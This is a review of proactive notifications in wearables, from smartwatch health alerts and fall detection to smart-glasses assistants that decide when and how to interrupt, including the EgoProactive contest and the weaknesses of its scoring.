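Some people won't wait for their next appointment after a notification. USC's *An Apple (Watch) a Day* describes a case from 2020 in which notifications about atrial fibrillation led to repeated, unnecessary visits to emergency rooms and clinics. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such visits are. The paper warns that blood-pressure notifications could have the same effect on some people.

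*False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* reports a small study of Samsung watches worn by people with an average age of 64. Fifteen of the 85 people who received a watch got an alert, and for ten of them an ECG patch worn at the same time showed no atrial fibrillation. Those ten had 35 false alerts, including 13 for one person. More than half of the false alerts came from noisy readings of a normal heartbeat. The researchers linked false alerts to lower perceived physical well-being and less confidence in managing chronic symptoms. People with and without false alerts were similar at the start, which makes it more plausible that the alerts caused these differences, but a group of ten is too small to be sure.

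Other heart monitors could create far more unnecessary work for doctors. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* covers 3,820 older Japanese adults with hypertension who used a home ECG monitor for three months. The monitor gave 1,700 of them at least one notice of possible atrial fibrillation, and doctors who reviewed the recordings confirmed it in 220. If all 1,700 had gone to a doctor, about seven in eight would not have had confirmed atrial fibrillation.

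Alerts can also lead people to seek too little care. Bress and colleagues worry that wearers who never get a blood-pressure alert will skip cuff checks. The guidelines they cite recommend a cuff check every year from age 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without additional risk factors. During setup, Apple reminds wearers that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification.

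### Which alerts count as medical devices

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from US medical device rules if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. Because intended use matters more than the sensor, an app that shows a runner's pulse to help pace a workout can fall outside the rules, while software that uses the same optical sensor to look for hypertension falls within them.

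The FDA put the hypertension feature in Class II, its middle risk category, and cleared it for use without a prescription. It cleared only the software and treated the watch as a general-purpose computer. The clearance doesn't allow Apple to present the feature as a diagnosis or a way to monitor treatment. The software can't keep learning from wearers after release, because Apple has to test and lock each new version first.

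Apple had to show that the feature was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. For the comparison it chose Viz HCM, which hospital doctors use to look for a rare heart-muscle disease on ECGs. Viz HCM has better sensitivity (68.4%) and specificity (99.1%) than Apple's feature, but only about 14% of its alerts are correct at the disease's base rate of 0.2%. In Apple's study, where 31% of participants had hypertension, 71% of alerts were correct. A regulator that compared only the share of correct alerts would therefore have ranked Apple's feature higher, despite its lower sensitivity and specificity.

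The FDA's summary lists other medical-device features on the watch, including those for irregular rhythms and sleep apnea. It does not mention Fall Detection or Crash Detection. A buyer can look up how often the watch misses hypertension, but Apple's instructions for Fall Detection and Crash Detection give no error rates.

### Defaults, switches and quiet modes

Wearers can control these three detectors separately:

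| Detector | Default | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fall Detection | Always on from age 55; only during workouts for younger adults setting up a new watch | Always on, only during workouts, or off |
| Crash Detection | On | On or off, for all paired devices together |
| Hypertension notifications | Off until the wearer sets them up | For people aged 22 and over who are not pregnant and have no previous diagnosis |

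The defaults for Fall Detection partly reflect who is likely to need it. When Apple introduced the feature in 2018, it turned it on automatically only for people over 65, according to MacRumors' *Apple Watch Series 4 Fall Detection Feature is Off by Default* (2018). Apple warns that physically active people are more likely to set it off by accident. The workout setting limits false alarms outside workouts, but it keeps the detector running during sports, when both hard impacts and real injuries are more likely.

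Crash Detection has no equivalent setting for use only while driving. Emergency workers quoted by Fox Business advise people who turn it off for skiing to turn it back on before they drive. People are bad at remembering to do this kind of thing. Fogarty and colleagues noted that office workers kept forgetting to turn off do-not-disturb. The Crash Detection switch covers all paired devices, so a skier can't turn it off on the phone in their coat and leave it on for the watch, where they would notice the alarm. Apple describes no setting that lets the wearer adjust the threshold for falls or crashes.

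Users could easily miss that turning off wrist detection, which tells the watch whether they are wearing it, also stops Fall Detection from calling for help automatically. An emergency call after a crash shares the wearer's location even if they have turned off Location Services. This exception is easy to defend because an ambulance crew needs to find the person. The devices process Crash Detection's sensor data themselves and discard it after detecting a crash, unless the user has agreed to share it with Apple.

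Apple doesn't say in its instructions for fall and crash alerts whether Do Not Disturb affects them. Muting the alarm but not the automatic call that follows would be worse than switching the detector off, because the wearer would lose the chance to cancel the call. An alarm that leads to an automatic call should therefore override quiet settings, and anyone who doesn't want that should be able to turn off the alarm and the call together, as Crash Detection's switch allows. A hypertension notification can wait until morning because it is based on 30 days of readings.

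## ProMemAssist: smart glasses that model working memory

A fall alert justifies an interruption whatever the wearer is doing, but the value of a reminder to put out napkins depends largely on whether the wearer has attention to spare. *ProMemAssist* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from the University of Toronto and Meta that estimates spare attention by modelling the wearer's working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at one time. A badly timed message can push some of that information out. The prototype compares this loss with the benefit of the message, much as Microsoft's alerting systems compared the value of an alert with the disruption it would cause.

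### What goes into the model

The glasses have a camera and microphones, and send pictures and sound to a laptop every second. Software on the laptop names the objects in view and transcribes speech. Each result becomes an item in the memory model, such as a picture of a banana or the sentence "There's gonna be four of us for dinner". A program called CLIP converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, so the software can calculate how similar any two items are.

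The model holds seven items, each with three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Recency** starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over 30 seconds, unless the glasses detect the same thing again.
- **Relevance** is the item's average similarity to what the wearer seems to be doing.
- **Importance** is a language model's opinion of how much the item matters in itself. A fire alarm might get 0.9 and an overheard advertisement 0.1.

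When an eighth item arrives, the software removes the one with the lowest combined score. Relevance counts for 40% of the score and the other two factors for 30% each. An item can therefore stay in the model for more than 30 seconds, but by then it is likely to be among the next removed.

The software groups related items into at most four episodes to work out what the wearer is doing. A language model summarizes each episode in a sentence, such as "The user is setting up a dinner table with guests". A new item joins an existing episode if it is similar enough to that episode's summary and items. Otherwise it starts a new episode.

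The limits of seven and four come from the psychologists George Miller and Nelson Cowan, respectively. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that Miller was cautious about what his number meant, and that psychologists still debate how to define and measure the limit. Alan Baddeley, whose theory ProMemAssist largely follows, attributes the limit to separate stores for different kinds of information, but ProMemAssist puts sights and sounds in the same list of seven.

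The exact limits probably matter less than how items enter the list. The camera records what is in front of the wearer, whether or not they notice it, so a cluttered table can fill the list with cutlery while the wearer is thinking about catching a train. The software also sometimes added items because of something the experimenter did. Gao and colleagues rightly describe the memory states as estimates rather than measurements of the wearer's mind.

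### How a message gets through

Each time the model changes, a language model reads the newest item, the episode summaries and a short history of earlier messages. It can propose new messages, each with an importance score, or none at all. A separate rule then calculates the utility of each proposed message:

utility = (0.6 × importance + 0.4 × relevance) − (displacement cost + interference cost)

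The displacement cost is the combined score of the lowest-scoring item in the model, which the message would push out. The interference cost measures how badly the message fits with speech already in the model. For each spoken item, the software subtracts its similarity to the message from 1, and it averages the results. It ignores visual items because its own messages are spoken. Pu and colleagues reason that someone discussing dinner can absorb a remark about forks more easily than someone discussing the weather.

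| Utility | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | Delivers the message immediately |
| Between 0 and 0.75 | Defers it and recalculates when the memory model changes |
| 0 or below | Discards it |

Suppose the wearer is laying a table, and the language model proposes the message "You might need more utensils for all guests", which has an importance of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.8. The working memory model contains three spoken items. Two are about dinner and have a similarity of 0.8 to the message, and the third is a question about tomorrow's weather, with a similarity of 0.2. The item that the message would displace has a combined score of 0.31. All these scores except the 0.31 are invented.

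value = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86

interference cost = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.40

utility = 0.86 − (0.31 + 0.40) = 0.15

The rule defers the message. If the weather question later drops out of the model and nothing else changes, the interference cost falls to 0.20 and the utility rises to 0.35, which is still far below the threshold.

### Why even a perfect message has to wait

The score of 0.31 comes from an example in the paper, in which a banana displaces an item with a recency of 0.3, a relevance of 0.4 and an importance of 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.31. The rule would defer even a message with the maximum importance and relevance of 1 and no interference cost, because its value would be 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and its utility would be 1 − 0.31 = 0.69.

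Pu and colleagues write that the value of a message can range from 0 to 2, the same range as the costs, but with their weights it cannot exceed 1. Immediate delivery is therefore possible only when the two costs add up to less than 0.25. Most messages would have a value below 1 and need even lower costs.

In the study, however, ProMemAssist immediately delivered 130 of the 218 messages that its language model proposed, or 60%. The published rule seems too strict to allow that many. The software may have added importance and relevance without weighting them, which would give the stated range of 0 to 2. The utensils message would then have a utility of 1.7 − 0.71 = 0.99 and go out immediately, as it does in the paper's dinner-table scenario. Or the software may have set the displacement cost to zero while the working-memory model still had empty slots, as it does early in each task. The paper's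 description of the rule includes neither. An assistant built from the printed formula would probably interrupt much less often than the one in the study, so its builder would need to test the threshold again.

The threshold also depends on the version of CLIP. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses CLIP to grade picture captions, multiplies its similarity scores by 2.5 to spread them more evenly between 0 and 1, and warns that other versions of CLIP could produce a different spread. The multiplier does not carry over to ProMemAssist, which compares its messages with written summaries rather than pictures, but the warning still applies. An update to CLIP could make the glasses deliver messages more or less often even if nobody changed the threshold.

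More seriously, the rule can suppress urgent warnings. The cook from the earlier example has left a pan on the stove and is on the phone in the next room. A warning that the oil is smoking might have an importance of 1, a relevance of 0.2 to the phone call and an interference cost of 0.8. With the same displacement cost of 0.31, its utility is 0.68 − 1.11 = −0.43, so the rule discards it. Being off-topic both lowers a message's value and raises its interference cost, and emergencies usually have nothing to do with what people are thinking about. Pu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks without urgency, and they acknowledge that urgent messages may need to override the rule.

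The rule also favors messages that closely match the contents of the memory model, and these messages often tell the wearer something they already know. Someone who has just said "I need more forks" does not need a reminder about utensils, yet the remark would raise the reminder's score. ProMemAssist's formula has no term for the probability that the user wants help, which Horvitz's rule includes, so the system relies on the language model not to propose unneeded messages.

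Psychologists also disagree about whether similarity reduces interference, and some theories predict that similar pieces of information disrupt each other more. Pu and colleagues respond that those theories concern people trying to memorize and recall things, whereas people wearing the glasses only have to use the advice in their current task. This distinction is plausible, but they did not test it.

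### Twelve people and four tables

Pu and colleagues tested ProMemAssist with 12 research engineers and scientists, recruited internally, who were familiar with consumer wearables. Each participant did four tabletop tasks of about three minutes: setting a dining table, organizing a desk, packing for a work trip and arranging a living-room table. An experimenter interrupted with scripted remarks. During the packing task, the experimenter said the conference was "business formal", a hint to pack the tie. Another remark, about a new coffee shop, was irrelevant.

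Participants used ProMemAssist for two tasks and a baseline system for the other two. The baseline received the same kinds of sensor information, but it had no memory model and no separate timing rule. A language model wrote each message and decided whether to deliver it. It was instructed to stay silent if a message would be repetitive, of little value or more disruptive than useful.

The experimenter counted a response as positive if the participant acknowledged a message or acted on it, for example by packing the medication after a reminder.

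| | ProMemAssist | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from the sensors | 395 | 534 |
| Messages proposed | 218 | 332 |
| Messages delivered immediately | 130 | 332 |
| Positive responses | 32 (24.6%) | 31 (9.3%) |
| Average time per message | 32 seconds | 13 seconds |

The last row is the total task time divided by the number of messages delivered immediately. ProMemAssist deferred another 31 messages and discarded 57. Pu and colleagues do not report how many of the deferred messages participants eventually heard.

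ProMemAssist got about as many positive responses as the baseline with 61% fewer messages. For each positive response, participants heard about three other messages from ProMemAssist and nearly ten from the baseline. That difference is large in practice, but ProMemAssist still spoke every 32 seconds, and few people would wear such glasses all day. The short tasks and constant remarks probably made both systems speak more often than they would in ordinary life.

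### How much credit does the memory model deserve?

The timing rule accounts for less than half of the reduction in messages. ProMemAssist delivered 202 fewer messages than the baseline. Its language model proposed 114 fewer before the rule was applied, and the rule held back the other 88. ProMemAssist received fewer sensor updates, and its language model was given a history of earlier messages, which may have reduced repetition. The baseline's published prompt has a space only for new information.

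Talking less would probably not have produced the result on its own. If the baseline had delivered 130 of its messages at random and people had responded at the same rate, it would have received about 12 positive responses, not 32. But people may pay more attention to an assistant that speaks less often, so the response rate might have risen even with random selection. A baseline with a message limit would have tested this. Pu and colleagues also did not remove parts of the formula one at a time, so nobody knows whether the interference cost, for instance, improved the timing.

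The participants' ratings give weaker support. On a seven-point scale, average frustration was 2.32 with ProMemAssist and 3.14 with the baseline (p = 0.043). None of the other nine ratings differed significantly, including those for timing, helpfulness and relevance. Participants rated ProMemAssist as less interruptive, at 4.45 against 5.18, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.158). They spent about the same time on the tasks with either system.

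If the systems were equally good and the ten ratings were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result below 0.05. The ratings are not independent, so that figure is only approximate, but one result of 0.043 is still not strong evidence. With only 12 participants, the study could also have missed real differences in the other ratings.

ProMemAssist was designed to improve timing, but participants did not rate it as significantly better timed. Pu and colleagues suggest that participants were too busy to notice subtle differences, and that they sometimes welcomed useful messages whenever they arrived. Some interviews were more favorable. One participant liked that ProMemAssist "wasn't always talking to me when I was in the middle of something".

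The count of positive responses also has weaknesses. The experimenter logged them during the sessions and later checked them against video. Participants did not know which system they were using, but the experimenter may have. A participant could also use a message without saying anything, or say "thanks" for one they did not need. A few expressive people could have given a large share of the 63 positive responses.

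Pu and colleagues did not count the moments when a participant needed help and the system gave none. Participants could complete each task in several reasonable ways, so there was no list of the help each person needed. The similar totals of 32 and 31 do not mean the two systems helped at the same moments. Some participants said the baseline's frequent messages made it more likely to give a useful reminder in time. ProMemAssist may have achieved its higher precision partly by giving up recall.

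### Control over the task and control over the glasses

Participants could not change how often ProMemAssist spoke or about what, or tell it that a message was wrong. In the interviews, five participants said they felt in control, five said they did not, and two gave mixed answers. All 12 had used the same systems, so the split probably reflects different ideas of control. Those who felt in control pointed out that they could ignore any message, while those who felt they lacked control often mentioned that they could not give the system feedback. The two with mixed views felt free to do the task their own way but unable to influence the assistant.

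Better timing did not seem to affect this sense of control, and participants' trust depended more on the quality of the messages. One participant said that a single unhelpful or misleading suggestion could put them off using the system again.

Pu and colleagues propose buttons for "not now" and for confirming that a message helped, and a setting for each user's tolerance for interruptions. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cites studies in which people differed in how much initiative they welcomed from smart speakers, which is a good reason not to give everyone the same threshold of 0.75. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold to 0.3 would let the utensils message through once the weather question had left the working-memory model. In 2026, Yuan and colleagues still list user-adjustable proactivity as future work for smart glasses.

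A single slider would not satisfy the participant who said, "I always forget my keys, tell me that automatically", because that person wants more reminders about keys, not more messages in general. ProMemAssist also has no long-term memory to record that they forget their keys. *MemoProAgent* (2026) tests reminders that depend on this kind of personal history. A language model succeeded 96% of the time when it received the right memory at the right moment, 38% without the timing, and 15% without the memory.

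Zhang and colleagues point out that the right choice between dismissing, repeating and undoing depends on whether the assistant informs, instructs or acts. ProMemAssist only speaks, so it doesn't need an undo button, but it needs to distinguish a user's "not now", which should defer a message, from "I already know", which should discard it.

Pu and colleagues also suggest showing wearers what is in the memory model and how the software scored a message. A wearer could then see that the glasses had stayed silent because of a television in the background, and correct the mistake. The researchers want wearers to be able to choose when the modelling runs, since it requires a camera and microphones that are always on.

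Letting wearers turn off the microphone could make the glasses more likely to talk over their conversations. The software calculates the interference cost only from speech the glasses have picked up, so with the microphone off it would have nothing to average and would presumably set the cost to zero. A wearer who turned off the microphone to protect a friend's privacy would then get more interruptions while talking to that friend. To prevent this, a designer could have the glasses show messages silently, or hold back everything except urgent warnings, whenever the microphone is off.

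## Sensible Agent: choosing how to interrupt as well as when

ProMemAssist could deliver, delay or drop a message, but it spoke every message it delivered. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google prototype for augmented-reality headsets that also chooses between speech and a picture, and between several ways for the wearer to reply. An icon at the edge of the display takes less attention than a spoken question, so an unwanted icon should do less harm.

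### One offer in a museum

Suppose a wearer stops in front of a painting in a crowded, slightly noisy museum. The prototype handles this in five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A pause in activity or a steady gaze prompts the software to take a single frame from the headset's camera.
2. **Scene.** GPT-4o, a model that accepts pictures, describes the place, the wearer's activity and whether their hands are busy. YAMNet, a sound classifier, assesses the noise.
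3. **Offer.** GPT-4o then reads this description along with six worked examples and proposes an action, a question format and an output channel. The format can be a list of choices, a yes-or-no question or an icon. Here it proposes information about the painting, offered through a silent icon, because the wearer may not hear speech.
4. **Reply.** A separate module turns on the reply methods that suit the situation. It rules out voice because of the noise, so the wearer accepts by looking at the icon for 3.5 seconds. For a yes-or-no question, they could nod or give a thumbs-up.
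5. **Answer.** GPT-4o writes a few sentences about the painting, and the headset reads them aloud.

In the third step, the software chooses an icon because speech might be inaudible. In the last step, it speaks the answer in the same noisy room, which partly defeats the purpose of choosing the icon.

The prototype also leaves out much of the decision to interrupt. The instructions to GPT-4o give it no option to stay silent, so every trigger leads to an offer. Lee and colleagues say they did not model when to prompt within a situation. They also entered some facts by hand, such as how familiar the task was and whether the wearer was in a hurry. A product would have to infer these facts or ask the wearer for them.

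### What people said they wanted

The design draws on a workshop with 12 Google staff, who came up with 45 situations where they would want unprompted help. Nine people mentioned predictable routines, such as starting the same music app on the bus. Six mentioned public places where talking to a device would be awkward, and five mentioned unfamiliar places or activities. Being rushed and not knowing what to ask for came up four times each. Ten suggested replying with hand gestures, though they said this fails when the hands are full.

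Forty people then responded to illustrated written scenarios. The 48 scenarios covered six activities, including cooking, commuting and reading a menu, and varied in noise, company, urgency and familiarity. Each person answered 24, which gave 960 responses. For each scenario, participants typed what they would want the assistant to do, then picked a question format and an output channel.

| Situation | Format | Share choosing it there | Share overall |
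|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar place or task | List of choices | 50% | 42% |
| Time pressure | Yes-or-no question | 48% | 36% |
| In company | Icon | 40% | 22% |
| Familiar place or task | Icon | 25% | 22% |

Whether other people were present made the biggest difference, while familiarity barely affected how much people wanted icons. Sound and pictures together were the most popular output overall, at 38%. People tended to prefer pictures without sound in crowded or quiet public places, and were more willing to accept speech when alone.

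Few people wanted the same format throughout an activity. Lee and colleagues report that people chose one format at least 80% of the time in 23 of 240 combinations of person and activity. But each person saw only three of the six activities, so there were at most 120 combinations. The corrected share is about 19% instead of 10%, which still supports adapting the format to the situation.

People rated the help as at least slightly useful in 97.6% of responses. This is weak evidence about how often an assistant should interrupt, because the researchers had asked them to imagine help they would want, so nobody received an offer they had not thought of themselves.

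### Ten people and a voice assistant

Lee and colleagues tested the prototype with ten Google employees, who went through twelve short scenarios in a headset. Some scenarios were 360-degree videos of places such as a bus or a grocery shop, and others were staged in a room. The comparison system was a voice assistant that waited for a spoken request.

| | Sensible Agent | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
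| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 21.1 | 65.0 |
| Effort (0 to 100) | 20.3 | 67.2 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 76.7 |
| Preference (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Time per exchange | 28.5 seconds | 16.4 seconds |

The differences in usability and frustration could be due to chance. The others are statistically significant, and the drop in mental demand is very large.

What caused the drop is much less clear. Participants tapped the headset when they were ready, and the experimenter then triggered the system, so nobody was interrupted in the middle of anything. With the voice assistant, people had to think of a question and say it aloud, while Sensible Agent supplied the question. One participant said, "I didn't even have to think to ask." An assistant that made the same offers but always spoke them might have scored just as well. The test didn't include that comparison, so it is decent evidence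 for offering suggestions but weak evidence for choosing the channel.

The quiet channels also had problems. One participant needed three seconds to work out what an icon meant. Five said that replying by gaze conflicted with reading, and deliberately looked away from the panel to avoid selecting something. Three wanted a sign that the headset had registered their reply.

In Google's own post about the project, Du and Lee (2025) treat the extra 12 seconds as acceptable, given how strongly people preferred the prototype. In a separate measurement, GPT-4o took an average of 6.2 seconds to produce an offer, which could explain about half of the gap. That delay is fine for someone standing in front of a painting, but a shopper walking down an aisle at a metre per second would be six metres past the shelf before the offer appeared. Of the 20 people who tried *Pro²Assist*, the task guide for augmented-reality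 glasses, 35% wanted help within one second.

### When an icon beats speech

Horvitz's cost-benefit rule can show what a quieter channel changes. For speech, take LookOut's benefit of 0.6 and cost of 0.4. Suppose an unwanted icon costs only 0.1, but the wearer notices just half of all icons. If *p* is the probability that the wearer wants help, the expected values compared with silence are:

speech = 0.6*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*)

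icon = 0.5 × [0.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*)]

The icon is better than silence once *p* passes 0.1 / 0.7, or 0.14. The missed icons don't affect this threshold, because an icon that nobody notices brings neither benefit nor cost. They do affect the choice between an icon and speech:

| | Stay silent | Show an icon | Speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary prompt** | below 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.54 | above 0.54 |
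| **Prompt with ten times the benefit** | below 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.10 | above 0.10 |

So an assistant should speak about the pan on the stove at probabilities where it should only show an icon about a painting.

How often wearers notice a prompt depends on the display and the moment. *MoPeDT* (2023), which presents a headset for research on peripheral vision, cites an experiment in which people noticed cues at the edge of their eyeglasses during everyday tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could switch to another channel if the wearer keeps ignoring a prompt. This makes sense for a warning, but it would be obnoxious for an optional offer, since the wearer may have seen the icon and not been interested.

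Sensible Agent reserves icons for low-stakes offers that the software is very confident about. An icon explains very little, so it works best when the wearer already knows what it will do. In the University of Maryland's *When AR Knows Before You Ask*, Lee gives the example of a timer icon for someone cooking a recipe they make regularly. Reserving icons for confident offers doesn't contradict the table, because the software can be very confident that a timer is the right thing to offer and still be unsure whether the cook wants one today.

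Less disruptive prompts also make it easier to justify interrupting often. In the example, switching from speech to icons lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.14. At 0.14, about six in seven prompts are unwanted. The rule allows each one, but unwanted icons add up, and thirty an hour could easily train a wearer to ignore that corner of the display. One proposed use of Sensible Agent is to suggest features that the wearer has never tried, such as virtual try-on while they shop for clothes. The maker gains from such a prompt and can easily justify sending it on the grounds that an icon is barely disruptive.

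### Prompts in front of someone who is moving

A silent prompt may still be unsafe, because text on a lens competes for the wearer's attention with whatever is behind it. This matters more on a pavement than in a museum.

The evidence on walking is mixed. In *AR You on Track?* (Rasch, Müller and colleagues, 2025), 26 people followed a changing path of lights on the floor while a headset showed them coloured spheres, and they had to say whether each sphere matched an earlier one. Depending on the condition, they walked 12% to 20% more slowly than without the task and strayed 7% to 11% further from the path. Content that stayed in front of the eyes generally disturbed walking less than content attached to the hand or chest. But when the memory task was harder, people took wider steps with the content in front of their eyes, possibly because they felt less stable.

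That task demanded constant attention, unlike an occasional icon. *Positioning Monocular Optical See Through Head Worn Displays in Glasses* (2025) cites an experiment by Lucero and Vetek in which minimal notifications on smart glasses did not interfere with people's vision as they walked along a busy street. Small, rare prompts may well be harmless for walkers, though a continuous display may not be.

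Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *On the Go with AR*, tested how much people overlook while wearing an AR headset. Twenty-four people walked along a corridor eight times, searching for glowing gems, some real and some virtual. On some walks, a moving green ring set their path and pace. On every walk, a virtual Godzilla 1.9 metres tall stood in a side passage. Eight people never noticed it. Of the 16 who did, 15 first saw it on a walk without the ring. People were also more likely to notice it when the headset showed few other virtual objects. They found real gems more reliably than virtual ones, so they might have noticed a real obstacle more often than Godzilla. Still, the ring, which was supposed to keep them on a safe path, made them look around less.

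The evidence is worse for driving, which is also more dangerous. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) tested 24 drivers in a real car on real roads. They read text messages that seemed to float ahead of them, and reported when they saw the brake lights of the car in front, a roadside target or a child-sized mannequin. The odds of detecting these were three to five times higher when there was no message to read. If the 576 events were spread evenly over the conditions, drivers missed or were late to report about 3% of them without a message and 10% to 15% with one.

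In 33 cases, eye tracking showed that the driver had looked straight at something without reporting it. Twenty-nine of these involved the brake lights, which were directly ahead, where a head-up display is supposed to keep the driver's eyes. Nobody completely missed the mannequin. The drivers knew what to look for, so these figures may understate the danger from something unexpected.

A display near the eyes can still be better than a phone. In the simulator experiment *Texting while driving using Google Glass* (2015), drivers who dictated messages through the glasses left their lane less often than those who dictated to a phone, though all texting made driving worse. The comparison depends on people reading the same messages at the same moments on either device.

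They may not. He, McCarley and colleagues (2018), in *Does wearable device bring distraction closer to drivers?*, sent messages to 29 students in a driving simulator. With a phone, the students took longer to open a message while driving than while sitting still. With Google Glass, they opened messages sooner, and took no longer while driving than while sitting still. Their position in the lane varied equally with both devices. He and colleagues conclude that people hold back less when a device seems less distracting. Another possible explanation is that picking up a phone is physically harder with a hand on the wheel, while Glass needs only a tap at the temple. Either way, the effort of reaching for the phone delayed drivers, and Glass removed that delay.

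Sensible Agent aims to lower the user's effort, so a version for outdoor use would need a rule that overrides its choice of channel. HeartSteps stayed silent whenever the user might be driving. Glasses could do the same, except for urgent warnings, and could hold text for walkers until they stop. Sensible Agent favours speech for activities such as cycling, but it was not tested in traffic.

### Who picks the channel

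Sensible Agent lets wearers reply by any method that is switched on, but Lee and colleagues don't describe a setting for choosing the output channel or turning a reply method off. The prototype also doesn't remember earlier choices. Lee and colleagues suggest a later version could learn, for instance, that someone prefers hand gestures even in a quiet room.

Some people would rather choose for themselves how help is delivered. Among *Pro²Assist* participants, 60% wanted text on the display, 30% wanted audio, and only 10% suggested adapting the channel to the task. A sensible compromise would let the wearer set firm limits, such as "never speak when I'm with other people", and let the software choose within them. Wearers could also pick their own icons, since Gao and colleagues note that the best icon for an event can depend on what a person already knows.

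Reply methods need the same kind of control, because an easy reply is also easy to give by accident. People nod while listening to a friend, and the headset could register the nod as a yes. Accidentally accepting a description of a painting wastes a few seconds, but the wearer should be able to require a more deliberate reply before the assistant sends a message or buys something, even though it takes more effort.

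## The EgoProactive challenge: testing whether models know when to stay silent

Sensible Agent had no option to stay silent. EgoProactive, a 2026 competition, tests how well models choose between interrupting and staying silent. Each model receives egocentric video, filmed from the wearer's point of view, of someone doing a practical task, and must make this choice after each segment of about eight seconds. The Wearable AI Workshop, whose organisers mostly work at Meta, ran the contest alongside two others at a computer vision conference in Malmö, with $21,000 in prizes.

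### Scripted tasks with an opening request

*Plan, Watch, Recover* (Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta made the videos. Participants wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses and followed a written script for a few minutes, making toast, tightening a faucet handle or putting on a wrist brace. Some scripts included a deliberate mistake, such as picking a screwdriver that didn't fit, and the steps to fix it. Each video comes with an opening request, for example "How do I decorate a notebook cover with stickers?", so the wearer has already asked for coaching before the model first decides whether to speak.

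The videos in Meta's *Wearable AI Dataset (ECCV 2026)* have blurred faces and no sound. Models therefore can't use the sound of talking, which was the most useful clue in the Carnegie Mellon office studies.

The organisers released 700 videos for development and kept a test set of equal size hidden. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (Umapathi, 2026), which describes the winning entry in the larger-model division, counts 1,947 scored decision points, 54.3% of which call for an interruption. Kundu and colleagues list 9,935 decision points for the 700 videos, 53.9% of which call for one. The smaller count averages fewer than three decision points per video, so it probably covers only part of the data, but the shares are almost the same. At that rate, an ideal coach would speak about every 15 seconds, roughly twice as often as ProMemAssist did.

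The labels come from the scripts. Software proposed when each step began and ended, and people checked and corrected the times. An "interrupt" label therefore usually means that the next step is due, not that the participant, who already had the script, needed to hear it.

Some labels are also odd. In a skateboard repair example from Kundu and colleagues, the script has the wearer pick up the wrong wrench and then overtighten a nut. The reference messages at those two points instruct the wearer to make these mistakes. A little later, GPT-5.2 advised switching to a proper skate tool, but the segment was labeled "silent", so this sensible advice counted as a false alarm. One example doesn't show how common such labels are, but it is a good reason not to read much into small differences between scores.

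### What macro-F1 rewards

An F1 score stays close to the lower of precision and recall. The official score, macro-F1, averages the F1 for interruptions and the F1 for silences.

Umapathi's first model answered in free text, writing either a marker for silence or a marker for interruption followed by a message. It interrupted at only 146 of the 1,058 moments when it should have, and at none of the 889 when it should have stayed silent.

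- **Interruptions:** precision is 100% and recall is 146 / 1,058, or 13.8%. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.138 / (1 + 0.138) = 0.24.
- **Silences:** the model stayed silent 1,801 times, and 889 of those silences were right. Precision is 49.4% and recall is 100%, so F1 is 0.66.
- **Macro-F1:** (0.24 + 0.66) / 2 = 0.45.

The same arithmetic gives the scores of some policies that ignore the video:

| Policy | Macro-F1 |
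|---|---|
| Never interrupt | 0.31 |
| Always interrupt | 0.35 |
| Toss a coin for each segment | 0.50 |
| Umapathi's free-writing model | 0.45 |
| Umapathi's final entry, on the hidden test | 0.72 |

By this measure, a model that decided whether to speak by flipping a coin would score higher than one that spoke rarely but was right every time it did. The coin-flipping model would also interrupt at half of the moments that call for silence, so many wearers would prefer the quieter one.

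### One token instead of a sentence

Umapathi attributes the free-writing model's tendency to stay silent to its training. A language model learns from every word it is supposed to produce, so most of the training concerned wording and only a small part concerned the decision to speak. Umapathi instead had the model produce a single token (the smallest unit of text it can write), either "yes" or "no". The software compares the probabilities of the two tokens and interrupts if "yes" passes a threshold. In development, this raised macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.70. Developers can also adjust the threshold without retraining the model.

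The contest did not score what the model said, so the winning entry fills in its messages from a template. The entry handles only the timing of a coach's messages, and someone would still have to build the part that generates the coaching itself.

The model also needs a record of its own recent behavior. It bases each decision on up to 32 frames from the video so far, the opening request, and the last four turns of the conversation, including its earlier decisions to interrupt. Without those turns, the model interrupted every time, because its input didn't show whether it had already given the instruction.

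To get more training data, Umapathi had an AI agent inspect 234 other clips and mark where a coach should speak. At first it produced 20 prompts for a task with about five steps. With revised instructions, it marked 53% of segments for interruption, close to the share in the contest. With looser instructions, the same kind of agent marked 11%. The rate thus varied almost fivefold depending on how the instructions described good coaching.

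In a cheaper method, a language model used written descriptions to label four times as many clips. Models trained on those labels did worse on unfamiliar video, apparently because the descriptions mentioned things the sampled frames did not show.

The final entry has 4.5 billion parameters and scored 0.7179 on the hidden test. An entry with 27 billion came third at 0.7055, and one with 28.9 billion scored only 0.5452. Size made little difference in Umapathi's own comparison, where versions with 2, 4 and 27 billion parameters all scored between 0.69 and 0.70. These results are encouraging for on-device processing, although the contest did not require anyone to run a model on glasses.

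The final entry had more difficulty with unfamiliar footage. On 140 videos from HoloAssist, a collection in which human instructors guide people through tasks, it scored 0.59 on a related measure, the geometric mean of the two F1 scores. On this measure, a model that always or never interrupts scores zero, and one that decides by coin flip scores about 0.50.

### How general-purpose models do

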